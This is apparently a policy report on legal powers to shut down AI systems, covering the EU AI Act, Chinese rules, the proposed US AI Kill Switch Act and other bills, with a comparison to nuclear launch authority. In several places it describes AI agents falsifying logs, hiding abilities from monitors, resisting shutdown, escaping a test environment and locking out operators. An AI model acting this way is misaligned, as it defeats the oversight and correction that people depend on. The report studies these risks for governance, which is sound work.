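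The department had a good reason to hide some of the document, since an impostor who knew the authentication questions could try to shut down a city's phones. That reason applies much less to the conditions that justify a shutdown. An AI protocol could keep its codes and contact numbers secret but publish its criteria, so that citizens and courts could judge whether officials had followed them.

### The European Union's power over models

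Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 93 of the act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

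The Commission would normally build a case first. It can demand documents and, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert. The Commission may also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission could argue that it may go straight to withdrawal. No member state has a veto, and the article sets no expiry date for restrictions.

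Providers usually get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides. The Commission can postpone this hearing in urgent cases, so the procedure need not take weeks. The power has more serious limits. It covers only the European market, so a provider could withdraw a model from European customers and keep running it elsewhere. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may exclude an agent that escapes from a laboratory. And the Commission's sanction is a fine, which comes too late to stop a system already doing damage.

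### China's emergency rules

China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular region during a major public security incident, if the State Council, the central government's cabinet, decides on or approves them. A provincial government therefore needs Beijing's approval. The restrictions would affect AI only by cutting off access to it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also let regulators suspend a provider's service for serious violations, which is closer to a product withdrawal than to a national halt.

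Two newer documents deal with AI risks more directly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which Chinese authorities updated in September 2025, emphasises keeping AI under human control. It is guidance, so it cannot give any official the authority to order a shutdown. The national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI safety among the risks that authorities should prepare for, but it relies on the general chain of command for emergencies. China's central government could probably halt a domestic AI service quickly, but its published rules are less specific about who would make that decision than the American procedure for mobile phones is.

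### Does existing law suffice?

The argument that governments need no new shutdown power depends on three premises: that any emergency serious enough to justify a society-wide halt would meet an existing statute's conditions, that the statute would cover the right companies and machines, and that those companies would obey at once and settle the legal questions later.

The premise about conditions is most convincing for the worst emergencies. If an AI system were crippling the country, a president could proclaim a threat of war, and Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The premise is much weaker for their own scenario, where there is no war, no foreign threat and perhaps no danger to the grid, so officials would have to exaggerate the emergency to make it fit a statute.

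Existing emergency powers are worded broadly enough that government lawyers could usually argue they cover an AI shutdown, but most of these arguments are untested. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a rogue system's electricity fast enough.

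The best evidence that a company would obey quickly is the June order, which Anthropic carried out within five hours despite doubts about its legality. Rozenshtein's article also supports this, since he thinks a credible threat to use the Defense Production Act may change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court. But Anthropic knew what it was being asked to stop and could stop it. In the test scenario, the falsified logs may convince the firm's managers that the government is mistaken. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option in such a case is a court order, which takes time.

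Defenders of existing law can still object that any new emergency power could be abused. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 statutory provisions that a president can already use by declaring a national emergency, and warns that some, including the power to close communications facilities, are alarmingly open to abuse. This is a reason to draft any new power narrowly, but also a reason against relying on the old ones. The conditions on existing powers concern wars, foreign property and electricity supply, and do not require officials to show that an AI system is dangerous, to choose the least disruptive way of stopping it or to say what would allow it to run again.

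## Proposed laws that would create a shutdown power

Several proposals would give governments a shutdown power specifically for AI, so that officials would no longer have to apply laws written for exports or telephone wires. None had become law by late November 2026. Depending on the proposal, a cabinet secretary, a state government, an independent agency or the AI companies would make the decision.

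### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would update these definitions by rule every year.

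Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

To order a shutdown, the secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and utilities. The secretary would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

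- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary could not order a halt merely because a model seemed capable of causing a catastrophe. But a loss of control need not involve any damage. The bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, so a coding agent that removed one to finish its task sooner might already qualify. A secretary who wanted a reason to act against a large AI company could probably find one, but might have to wait for a feared disaster to begin before ordering a halt.

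The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Neither case clearly qualifies under the bill. In the Anthropic case, Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers what they asked for, without escaping or hiding anything. The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

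The government could reply that a test is no longer structured once the models have left the test environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming gives this argument slight support because it specifies a controlled environment. The drafters had probably not considered such a case, since the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

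The bill would not help much with the falsified-logs scenario either. The hacking firm is too small to be covered and doesn't offer its agent to anyone else. The original model's developer may be covered but has no control over the agent. Lieu has also said, according to his office, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The requirement to maintain a shutdown capability partly addresses this criticism, but only for companies the bill covers.

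Any order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown itself might do. It mentions possible disruption to critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the rules on capability. A court might read such a duty into the word "proportionate", but a hospital that depends on the model would be safer if the bill stated the duty.

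After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the reasons for the order. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require a public explanation.

For its first appeal, the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who gave the order to reconsider it. The order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not reply within five days of the request, it would count as refused.

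The company would have 60 days from the order to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit for independent review, but the judges could take much longer to rule. The company could ask them to suspend the order in the meantime, since nothing in the bill prevents it. Only the company that received the order may petition, so Legion LegalTech could not have used this procedure in June.

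Still, Anthropic would have been in a stronger position under this bill than it was in June, because it would have known which court to go to and could have argued that no covered incident had occurred. The bill has weaknesses at the later stages. An order has no end date, and the penalty for disobeying it, up to $20 million a day, follows only after a hearing. U.S. Congress records list the bill as H.R. 9917, and it was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

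### Consultation and concurrence in the text

The bill requires the Homeland Security secretary to decide "in consultation with" the Commerce secretary and the intelligence director. It does not require their agreement, so the Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown even if both advised against it. The bill also does not require the Homeland Security secretary to record their advice or explain a decision to reject it.

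The CISA director does not provide a second approval either, because the director is the secretary's subordinate and the phrase "acting through" determines only which office does the work. The president has no formal role in the decision but can dismiss all four officials, so a determined president could probably obtain an order or prevent one.

A duty to consult can still improve a decision. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, and the intelligence director may know whether a foreign government is involved. A court could probably set aside an order if the secretary had ignored the duty altogether. But a short phone call might satisfy the duty, and even a long consultation may not settle the facts. In June, officials from several agencies conferred for most of a day without settling whether weaker models could do the same things as Fable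 5.

Requiring all three officials to agree would be a stronger check, but it could delay the order if one of them was unreachable or undecided. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the secretary act alone at first and requiring the other two to agree before the order could continue beyond a few days.

### Bills that leave the decision to companies

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would not give any official the authority to order a shutdown.

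Stanciuc (2026) reported on 15 September, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators expected no quick progress on this or two other AI bills. The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He warned that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

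Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. It too would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his press release, which Targeted News Service carried.

Leaving the decision to companies protects them from a hostile administration and lets a company that sees a problem act without first persuading an official. But the company also bears the cost of stopping, and it may not know that its own model is responsible for the problem. In July, OpenAI went four days without knowing that its model was responsible for one.

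The Kennedy approach also provides no way to resolve a disagreement like the one over Fable 5, so the government would have to use export controls again.

### California and the November outlines

California has gone further than Congress in preparing a government power to shut down AI. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to accelerate independent oversight of AI and advance work on a kill switch, one of the proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues refer to. The state published recommendations for legislation on 18 November.

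Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* summarises proposed measures in California that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The measures would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and require companies to have verified protocols for containing risks. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on these measures from January.

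The word "immediate" suggests that officials would act first and courts would review the order afterwards, as under the AI Kill Switch Act. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect the company more, but getting it might take hours or days. The legislature could compromise by letting officials act at once and requiring them to defend the order before a judge within a fixed time.

A California order could affect users far outside the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and a company that cannot tell which users an order covers may switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

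In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a standard that could justify a halt before anyone was hurt. Jacobs described the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections. If California then created its own power, a model might have to be stopped whenever either government ordered it, even if the other had examined the same evidence and decided to let the model run.

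Bureau of AI criticises both proposals because neither "emergency" nor "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would justify a shutdown. The criticism is fair, but a detailed list would leave gaps because legislators cannot foresee every way an AI system might become dangerous. The list in the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, apparently does not cover the two incidents its sponsors cite. A general standard would be more acceptable if the official had to state the evidence in writing when giving the order.

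In Britain, supporters of a kill switch have sought an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government had rejected calls for such a switch by mid-September, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The full remark in Hale's title ends with "created in the US", and a British law would have limited reach over foreign systems. A minister could order servers in Britain to stop, but many of the models British users rely on run elsewhere.

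### An independent agency with deadlines

Rasser proposes taking the decision away from cabinet secretaries. Congress would create an independent agency to review the security of frontier models and separately give it the legal power to act on its findings. He argues that the government needs both a credible evaluator, so that its orders are supported by tested findings, and legal authority for that evaluator, so that the government doesn't resort to unsuitable emergency tools.

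For a credible and acute threat, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The agency carries out an emergency review within 72 hours.
2. If the threat is real, it issues a temporary order that is proportionate to the danger.
3. Independent evaluators check the finding.
4. The agency publishes or files a written determination within 30 days, and the courts can review the result.

An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and no restriction could continue without an independently validated finding. The evaluators would have something close to a delayed veto, because the agency could start a restriction without them but could not maintain it.

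Rasser also wants a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a software patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify temporary restrictions on access. If this system had existed in June, the agency could have received Amazon's report on Thursday the 11th and finished its first review by Sunday. If the agency had confirmed Anthropic's later finding that weaker models could do the same things, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online with a patch.

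Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, although developers test their own models for months, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. Those results would come from a 30-day review of every frontier model before release. His emergency power thus depends on this review, which is a much larger intervention in ordinary business. The plan would also need more funding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would use as the agency's technical core, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year.

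The center has conducted more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers to examine models before release, which gives the proposal some support. But three days is a long time if an agent is already breaking into hospitals. Rasser would allow an "emergency order" for an acute national security threat and may intend it to come sooner, though the 72-hour procedure puts the review first. The procedure seems better suited to a flawed product that the developer still controls than to an agent that has escaped.

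A power over training would take effect earlier than any of these shutdown powers. In November Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training. This could prevent a dangerous model from being created, but officials would have to judge a system before anyone could test it, and the power would not stop a model already in use.

### Misuse, capture and unclear authority

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would decide but much less clear about when, because it defines loss of control broadly. California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act outline would let officials act earlier, but under standards they could interpret in many ways.

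Unclear standards make political misuse easier. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a cabinet secretary wide discretion over a handful of very large companies, so suspicions of retaliation like those in June could easily recur. The order would take effect before anyone independent had reviewed the reasons for it. An administration could threaten a shutdown to win concessions on an unrelated issue.

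Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process". It already has power without much process, as Rozenshtein argued in June in an essay that Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises. A statute with stated conditions, a report to Congress and a named court would be an improvement. However, the bill does not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export letter, so an administration could use whichever power had fewer conditions. Congress would also have to limit the existing powers to get the full benefit of a new procedure.

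Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Sacks, the White House adviser, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. The concern is reasonable when a rule would control who may train new models, because an established developer could benefit if the government blocked a rival. It applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act, which burdens companies with large AI revenues but not their smaller competitors.

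A company could still use a shutdown power to get a competitor's product withdrawn. Rasser says the June order, which began with Amazon's private warning, already worked this way. He would require conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, unclassified findings, public funding instead of industry fees, and fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. These safeguards would reduce the risk of capture, but a president could try to remove the leaders anyway, and companies would still employ many of the people best able to evaluate frontier models.

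### The switch as a target

A mechanism that can stop an important AI system would also be useful to an attacker. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that mandatory switches for AI agents would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device for telephones that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It protected calls from ordinary eavesdroppers but gave investigators a way to obtain the keys, and critics feared that criminals or foreign spies would obtain them too.

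The comparison is only partly right, because the Clipper Chip was designed to give the government access, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with each company. A company that runs its own model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within five hours, so the bill would add little that an intruder could exploit at such companies.

The danger is greater where a law requires a remote switch that would not otherwise exist, for example in an agent that helps run a water utility. An attacker who found the switch could stop the agent at the worst moment. A standard design would increase the risk, because one flaw could expose many systems at once. The bill requires CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, so the agency would need to consider what attackers could learn from them.

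Attackers might be able to trigger a shutdown by forging an order instead of breaking into the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to confirm to the secretary that it has complied, but gives the company no way to confirm that the secretary sent the order. An impostor could call a data centre, claim to speak for CISA and threaten large fines. Congress could easily require every order to pass through a single known office, as the federal protocol for mobile-phone shutdowns does.

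A switch can also fail because the AI system has disabled it. Another opinion article, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A separate switch beyond the AI's reach would help, but each additional switch is another thing to protect from human attackers. This is a reason to limit mandatory switches to systems whose failure would be worse than an unwanted shutdown.

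### The proposals compared

The two AI Emergency Button Acts share a row in the table. "Not settled" marks questions that the final legislation would have to answer.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who else has a say | When it applies | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary, through the CISA director | Commerce secretary and intelligence director must be consulted; neither can veto | After a covered incident | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days; neither automatically suspends the order |
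| AI Emergency Button Acts (Kennedy and Kean) | The company, according to Kennedy | No federal official | When the company chooses | No government order to review |
| California's recommendations | State government | Not settled | In an emergency | Not settled |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Not settled | During a serious and immediate danger | Not settled |
| Rasser's agency | Independent federal agency | Independent evaluators must validate the finding for the order to continue | After a 72-hour review of an acute threat | Written determination within 30 days, then the courts |

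## Sole and shared authority in the nuclear launch debate

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials. The U.S. president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. Lawmakers, officers and scholars have argued about this sole authority for decades. Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI bill, also sponsors one that would stop a president from using nuclear weapons first without the approval of Congress.

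### How a launch order works

Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch rests mainly on policy and tradition, with support from the constitutional role of commander in chief. Senior officers may give advice if the president wants it, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

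US planners built the launch system around a surprise missile attack, in which events would go roughly as follows:

1. Satellites pick up the heat of missile engines, and military warning teams assess within minutes whether an attack is under way.
2. Officers at the Pentagon's command centre connect the president to a conference with whichever senior advisers they can reach.
3. The president chooses a strike from a book of prepared options, asks for a different one, or decides to wait. A military aide always carries the book nearby in a briefcase called the football.
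4. The president proves his or her identity with a code from a card called the biscuit.
5. The command centre sends the forces an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes for authenticating the order and unlocking the weapons.
6. Launch crews compare the message with codes in their own safes and, if these match, launch.

The president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The command centre could then send the message in about a minute, and land-based missiles could take off two minutes after the crews received it. Submarines would need about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

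The president's code card, known as the "biscuit", only verifies the president's identity. It does not hold codes that fire the weapons, though many people believe it does. Bill Clinton reportedly misplaced his for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life.

A president could also order a strike when nobody was attacking. The procedure would be much the same, but without incoming missiles there would be no deadline, so staff at the command centre could ask questions and bring in advisers. Neither the staff nor the advisers could veto the order.

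### What the two-person rule controls

Below the president, almost every step requires at least two people. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles and "vote" to launch by turning their keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused.

The two-person rule prevents an officer from launching nuclear weapons alone, but it governs only how the military executes an order. The president can still decide alone to order a launch.

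Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared the nine nuclear-armed states in *The Finger on the Button* and found that governments involve more than one person in a nuclear launch in several ways. Two people may have to act physically at the same time, a second person may have to verify each step, or separate chains of command may control the missiles and the warheads. In some countries, a verifier close to the leader who gives the order checks only whether the order is genuine.

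Experts disagree about whether the US defence secretary has any role in a presidential order to launch nuclear weapons. Some sources say the secretary confirms that the order came from the president, while former defence secretary William Perry says the order can bypass the secretary. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the secretary has no veto in either case.

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code supplied from outside. The United States has used them since the 1960s, although its submarines received a comparable device only around 1997. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish these enabling codes from authenticating codes, which show that the person giving the order has the authority to do so. Without the enabling code, a crew that knows an order is valid still cannot launch, and a thief cannot use a stolen warhead.

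British submarines have no such locks. The Ministry of Defence says they are unnecessary because so many people on board must act together.

### The always/never problem

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet. For example, an extra lock makes a stolen weapon less dangerous, but someone may lose the code in a war.

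American presidents have changed their minds about the right balance. In the 1950s, warning systems and communications were poor, and Dwight Eisenhower feared that commanders under attack would be unable to reach him. So he authorised them in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, a practice called predelegation. His 1959 instructions covered major attacks that left no time or means to contact the president.

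In January 1961 John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that, under these instructions, a subordinate commander facing substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders in force until 1968 were even more dangerous. They provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. Lyndon Johnson changed the orders on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers.

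The last known predelegation ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, who formerly led US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications also made it easier to return the decision to the president.

### The case for sole authority

Defenders of sole authority argue that a president may have only minutes to respond, that deterrence requires a guaranteed response, and that an elected civilian must control the weapons.

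Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the continental United States. Detecting and confirming the attack uses up much of that time. If the president needed a second official's agreement, that person might be dead, unreachable or undecided when the missiles arrived.

This is a good argument about retaliation, but it does not apply to a president who wants to strike first. Even under attack, the president could wait, because enough US weapons would survive to strike back later. Perry and his co-author Tom Collina would also take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option to launch on warning. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replies that the missiles' guidance systems might not restart reliably. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put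 their missiles back on alert. These are serious objections to taking the missiles off alert, but they do not show that one person should be able to start a nuclear war.

Acting quickly also makes a false alarm more dangerous. In 2018 a Hawaiian official mistakenly sent residents a missile warning, and the state took 38 minutes to correct it by text message, longer than a Russian missile would have taken to arrive. The military had detected no threat that day, but a similar mistake during a crisis might be harder to dismiss.

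Sharing launch authority might weaken deterrence, because an enemy might be more willing to attack if it thought American officials could disagree about retaliating. But Lewis and Tertrais find little evidence that potential adversaries take countries with more collective arrangements less seriously. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* argues that if the government can quickly transfer launch authority after a president's death, it should also be able to reach a few more officials while the president is alive. The evidence on both sides is thin because no enemy has tested any of these systems with a nuclear attack.

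Sole authority began partly as a restraint on the military. Knight-Boyle shows that generals drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and that the war secretary and the army chief of staff approved it, with little involvement from President Harry Truman. Truman took control of any further use in August 1945. According to the opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing, no general, admiral or defence secretary may order the use of nuclear weapons today because the weapons must be under political control.

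But this premise shows only that an elected civilian must agree to a launch, not that one elected civilian should be able to decide alone. The vice president and the Speaker of the House are elected too, and requiring their consent would not give the generals any more power.

At present, the main restraint on a reckless president is officers' duty to refuse illegal orders. Kehler says he would have asked why the president was considering nuclear weapons at all. But only the head of Strategic Command and the officers at the command centre would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. Missile crews in underground bunkers would know almost nothing about the reasons for an order and would normally presume it was lawful.

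Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any launch order in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. The officers would not have been obliged to comply. Weaver considers an unprovoked launch very unlikely but sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify.

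### Proposals to share the decision

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose requiring two certifications for a first strike. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack.

Betts and Waxman argue that certification would also make officers more likely to carry out a valid order, which under the current system they might disobey because they doubted its authenticity or legality. It would also help protect against false orders inserted by hackers or an aide.

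Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue over whether an enemy attack was under way, and that unelected officials would gain what amounts to a veto. She also doubts that a defence secretary the president appointed would be an independent check. The last two criticisms are in tension, since a secretary who always agreed with the president would never use the veto. But together they show why it is hard to choose the second person, who needs both democratic legitimacy and independence from the president.

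The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposes that the command centre send a launch order only if two other high-level officials from the presidential line of succession confirm it. Such officials can have their own democratic mandate, and the president cannot dismiss the vice president or the leaders of Congress for refusing to confirm an order.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to decide on first use. Markey's Senate version of their bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would ban federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that someone has carried out a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Two appointed officials would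 therefore control whether the president could retaliate without Congress. Read literally, the bill might also ban a launch on warning, because no nuclear strike has taken place while the missiles are still in the air.

In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, the nuclear expert Bruce Blair pointed out that if a war lasted for years, a president might eventually use nuclear weapons unwisely under the original declaration. Requiring express authorisation reduces this risk but does not remove it, since Congress could authorise strikes early in a war and be unable to withdraw permission quickly. Knight-Boyle also expects a constitutional dispute over limiting the commander in chief during wartime.

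Another approach is to deliberate more beforehand. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that every prepared strike option undergo a full policy and legal review, and that the defence secretary approve each one after consulting other senior officials. Military lawyers already review the options, so this would extend an existing practice. A president could still choose a lawful option at a terrible moment.

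None of these reforms seems likely soon. Dumbacher notes that few members of Congress have supported the first-use bills, although 61 per cent of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, which she regards as an argument for eliminating them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, the alternatives have rarely been compared systematically.

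### How four other countries divide the power

*Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, a scholarly article on US launch authority, places national systems on a scale from centralised to collective, with the United States at one extreme. Governments keep many details secret, so the formal rules in the table may differ from what would happen in a crisis.

| Country | Who may order a launch | Who else takes part | What is uncertain |
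|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation | Whether either could block it |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official help authenticate the order | Whether the prime minister would decide with other ministers |
| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Executive Council, under the national security adviser, advises and carries out decisions | Who sits on the councils, and whether the prime minister could act without the adviser |
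| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Senior ministers and military chiefs | How much control the army chief now has in practice |

In Russia, the president and the defence minister each reportedly have a communications briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff probably does too. Lewis and Tertrais cite Blair's account that, in the Soviet system, the president and defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, but only the General Staff and force commanders together had the ability. Nobody outside the Russian government can be sure how much of that arrangement survives.

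The British prime minister has more support, and possibly more constraint, than the formal rule suggests. Britain has a tradition of collective cabinet decisions. Some historians thought the chief of the defence staff also had to add his own codes, but former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that this was wrong. Each prime minister also writes letters telling the four submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Past options included retaliating, not retaliating, using their own judgement and placing themselves under an ally's command.

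According to the Stimson Center, India announced its two councils in a short press release in January 2003 and has not officially disclosed their membership. The political scientist Vipin Narang, whom Lewis and Tertrais quote, thinks the prime minister may in practice be unable to release weapons without the national security adviser, who connects the political leaders to the nuclear forces. If so, an appointed official might have a veto that is not in any published rule.

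Lewis and Tertrais report a voting rule for only one of the four countries, Pakistan. Its National Command Authority seeks consensus but can decide by majority if it doesn't reach one. Even in 2019, they thought military leaders would probably make the real decision, although the prime minister and four other civilians were also members.

Reforms in November 2025 strengthened the army further. They abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had been a military member of the authority, and created a commander for the country's nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation (The Express Tribune), and the commander reports to the army chief (South Asian Voices). General Aamer Raza became the first commander in July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*).

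Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says the amendment gives the army chief full command over the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. An opinion article in Asia Times argues that the authority to use the weapons has not changed, because the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. Both accounts could be accurate, since the civilians may keep their votes while the army controls the weapons, the information and the careers of the people who would carry out an order.

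### What the comparison implies for AI

Requiring more people to approve a nuclear launch makes a launch less likely, which is usually what reformers want. The same requirement for an AI shutdown could leave a dangerous system in operation, because the AI keeps running if officials cannot agree. Lieu can therefore consistently want to require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike while letting a cabinet secretary order an AI shutdown after only consulting others.

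A mistaken shutdown is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken launch. Fable 5 was available again less than three weeks after the June order, whereas nobody can undo a nuclear strike. This makes sole authority more acceptable for a short halt than for a launch. The argument weakens as people come to depend on the systems. If hospitals or grid operators rely on AI, people may die before anybody reverses a mistaken order. The need for a second approval should therefore depend more on what would stop working than on how capable the model is.

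Delay can also have permanent effects, because an escaped agent might copy itself to machines that nobody can find. A shutdown system therefore has its own always/never problem. It should always work against a dangerous AI system, and it should never let a mistaken official or an impostor stop a hospital's software.

The time-pressure argument for sole nuclear launch authority applies only to some AI emergencies. A missile's flight time gives the president a known deadline, which officials did not have in June. But one person may need the power to act at once if an AI agent can spread further within minutes. A shutdown rule could follow Betts and Waxman's exception for an enemy attack and require a second approval unless serious harm is already under way. That rule would raise the same dispute over who decides that the exception applies.

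That dispute could be harder to resolve for AI shutdowns because the evidence is often worse. US warning teams compare satellite data with radar, which works on a different physical principle, so one faulty sensor is less likely to mislead them. An alarm about an AI system may come from a single competitor's test, or from logs the system has falsified. An official who wants to act alone should, where time allows, have evidence from at least two independent sources.

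Deterrence is a weak argument for sole authority over AI shutdowns. Nuclear retaliation is supposed to prevent an attack because an enemy expects it, but a shutdown works by stopping the system. The threat of a shutdown might make companies more careful, but that effect would not depend much on whether one official could order it in five minutes or three could order it in an hour.
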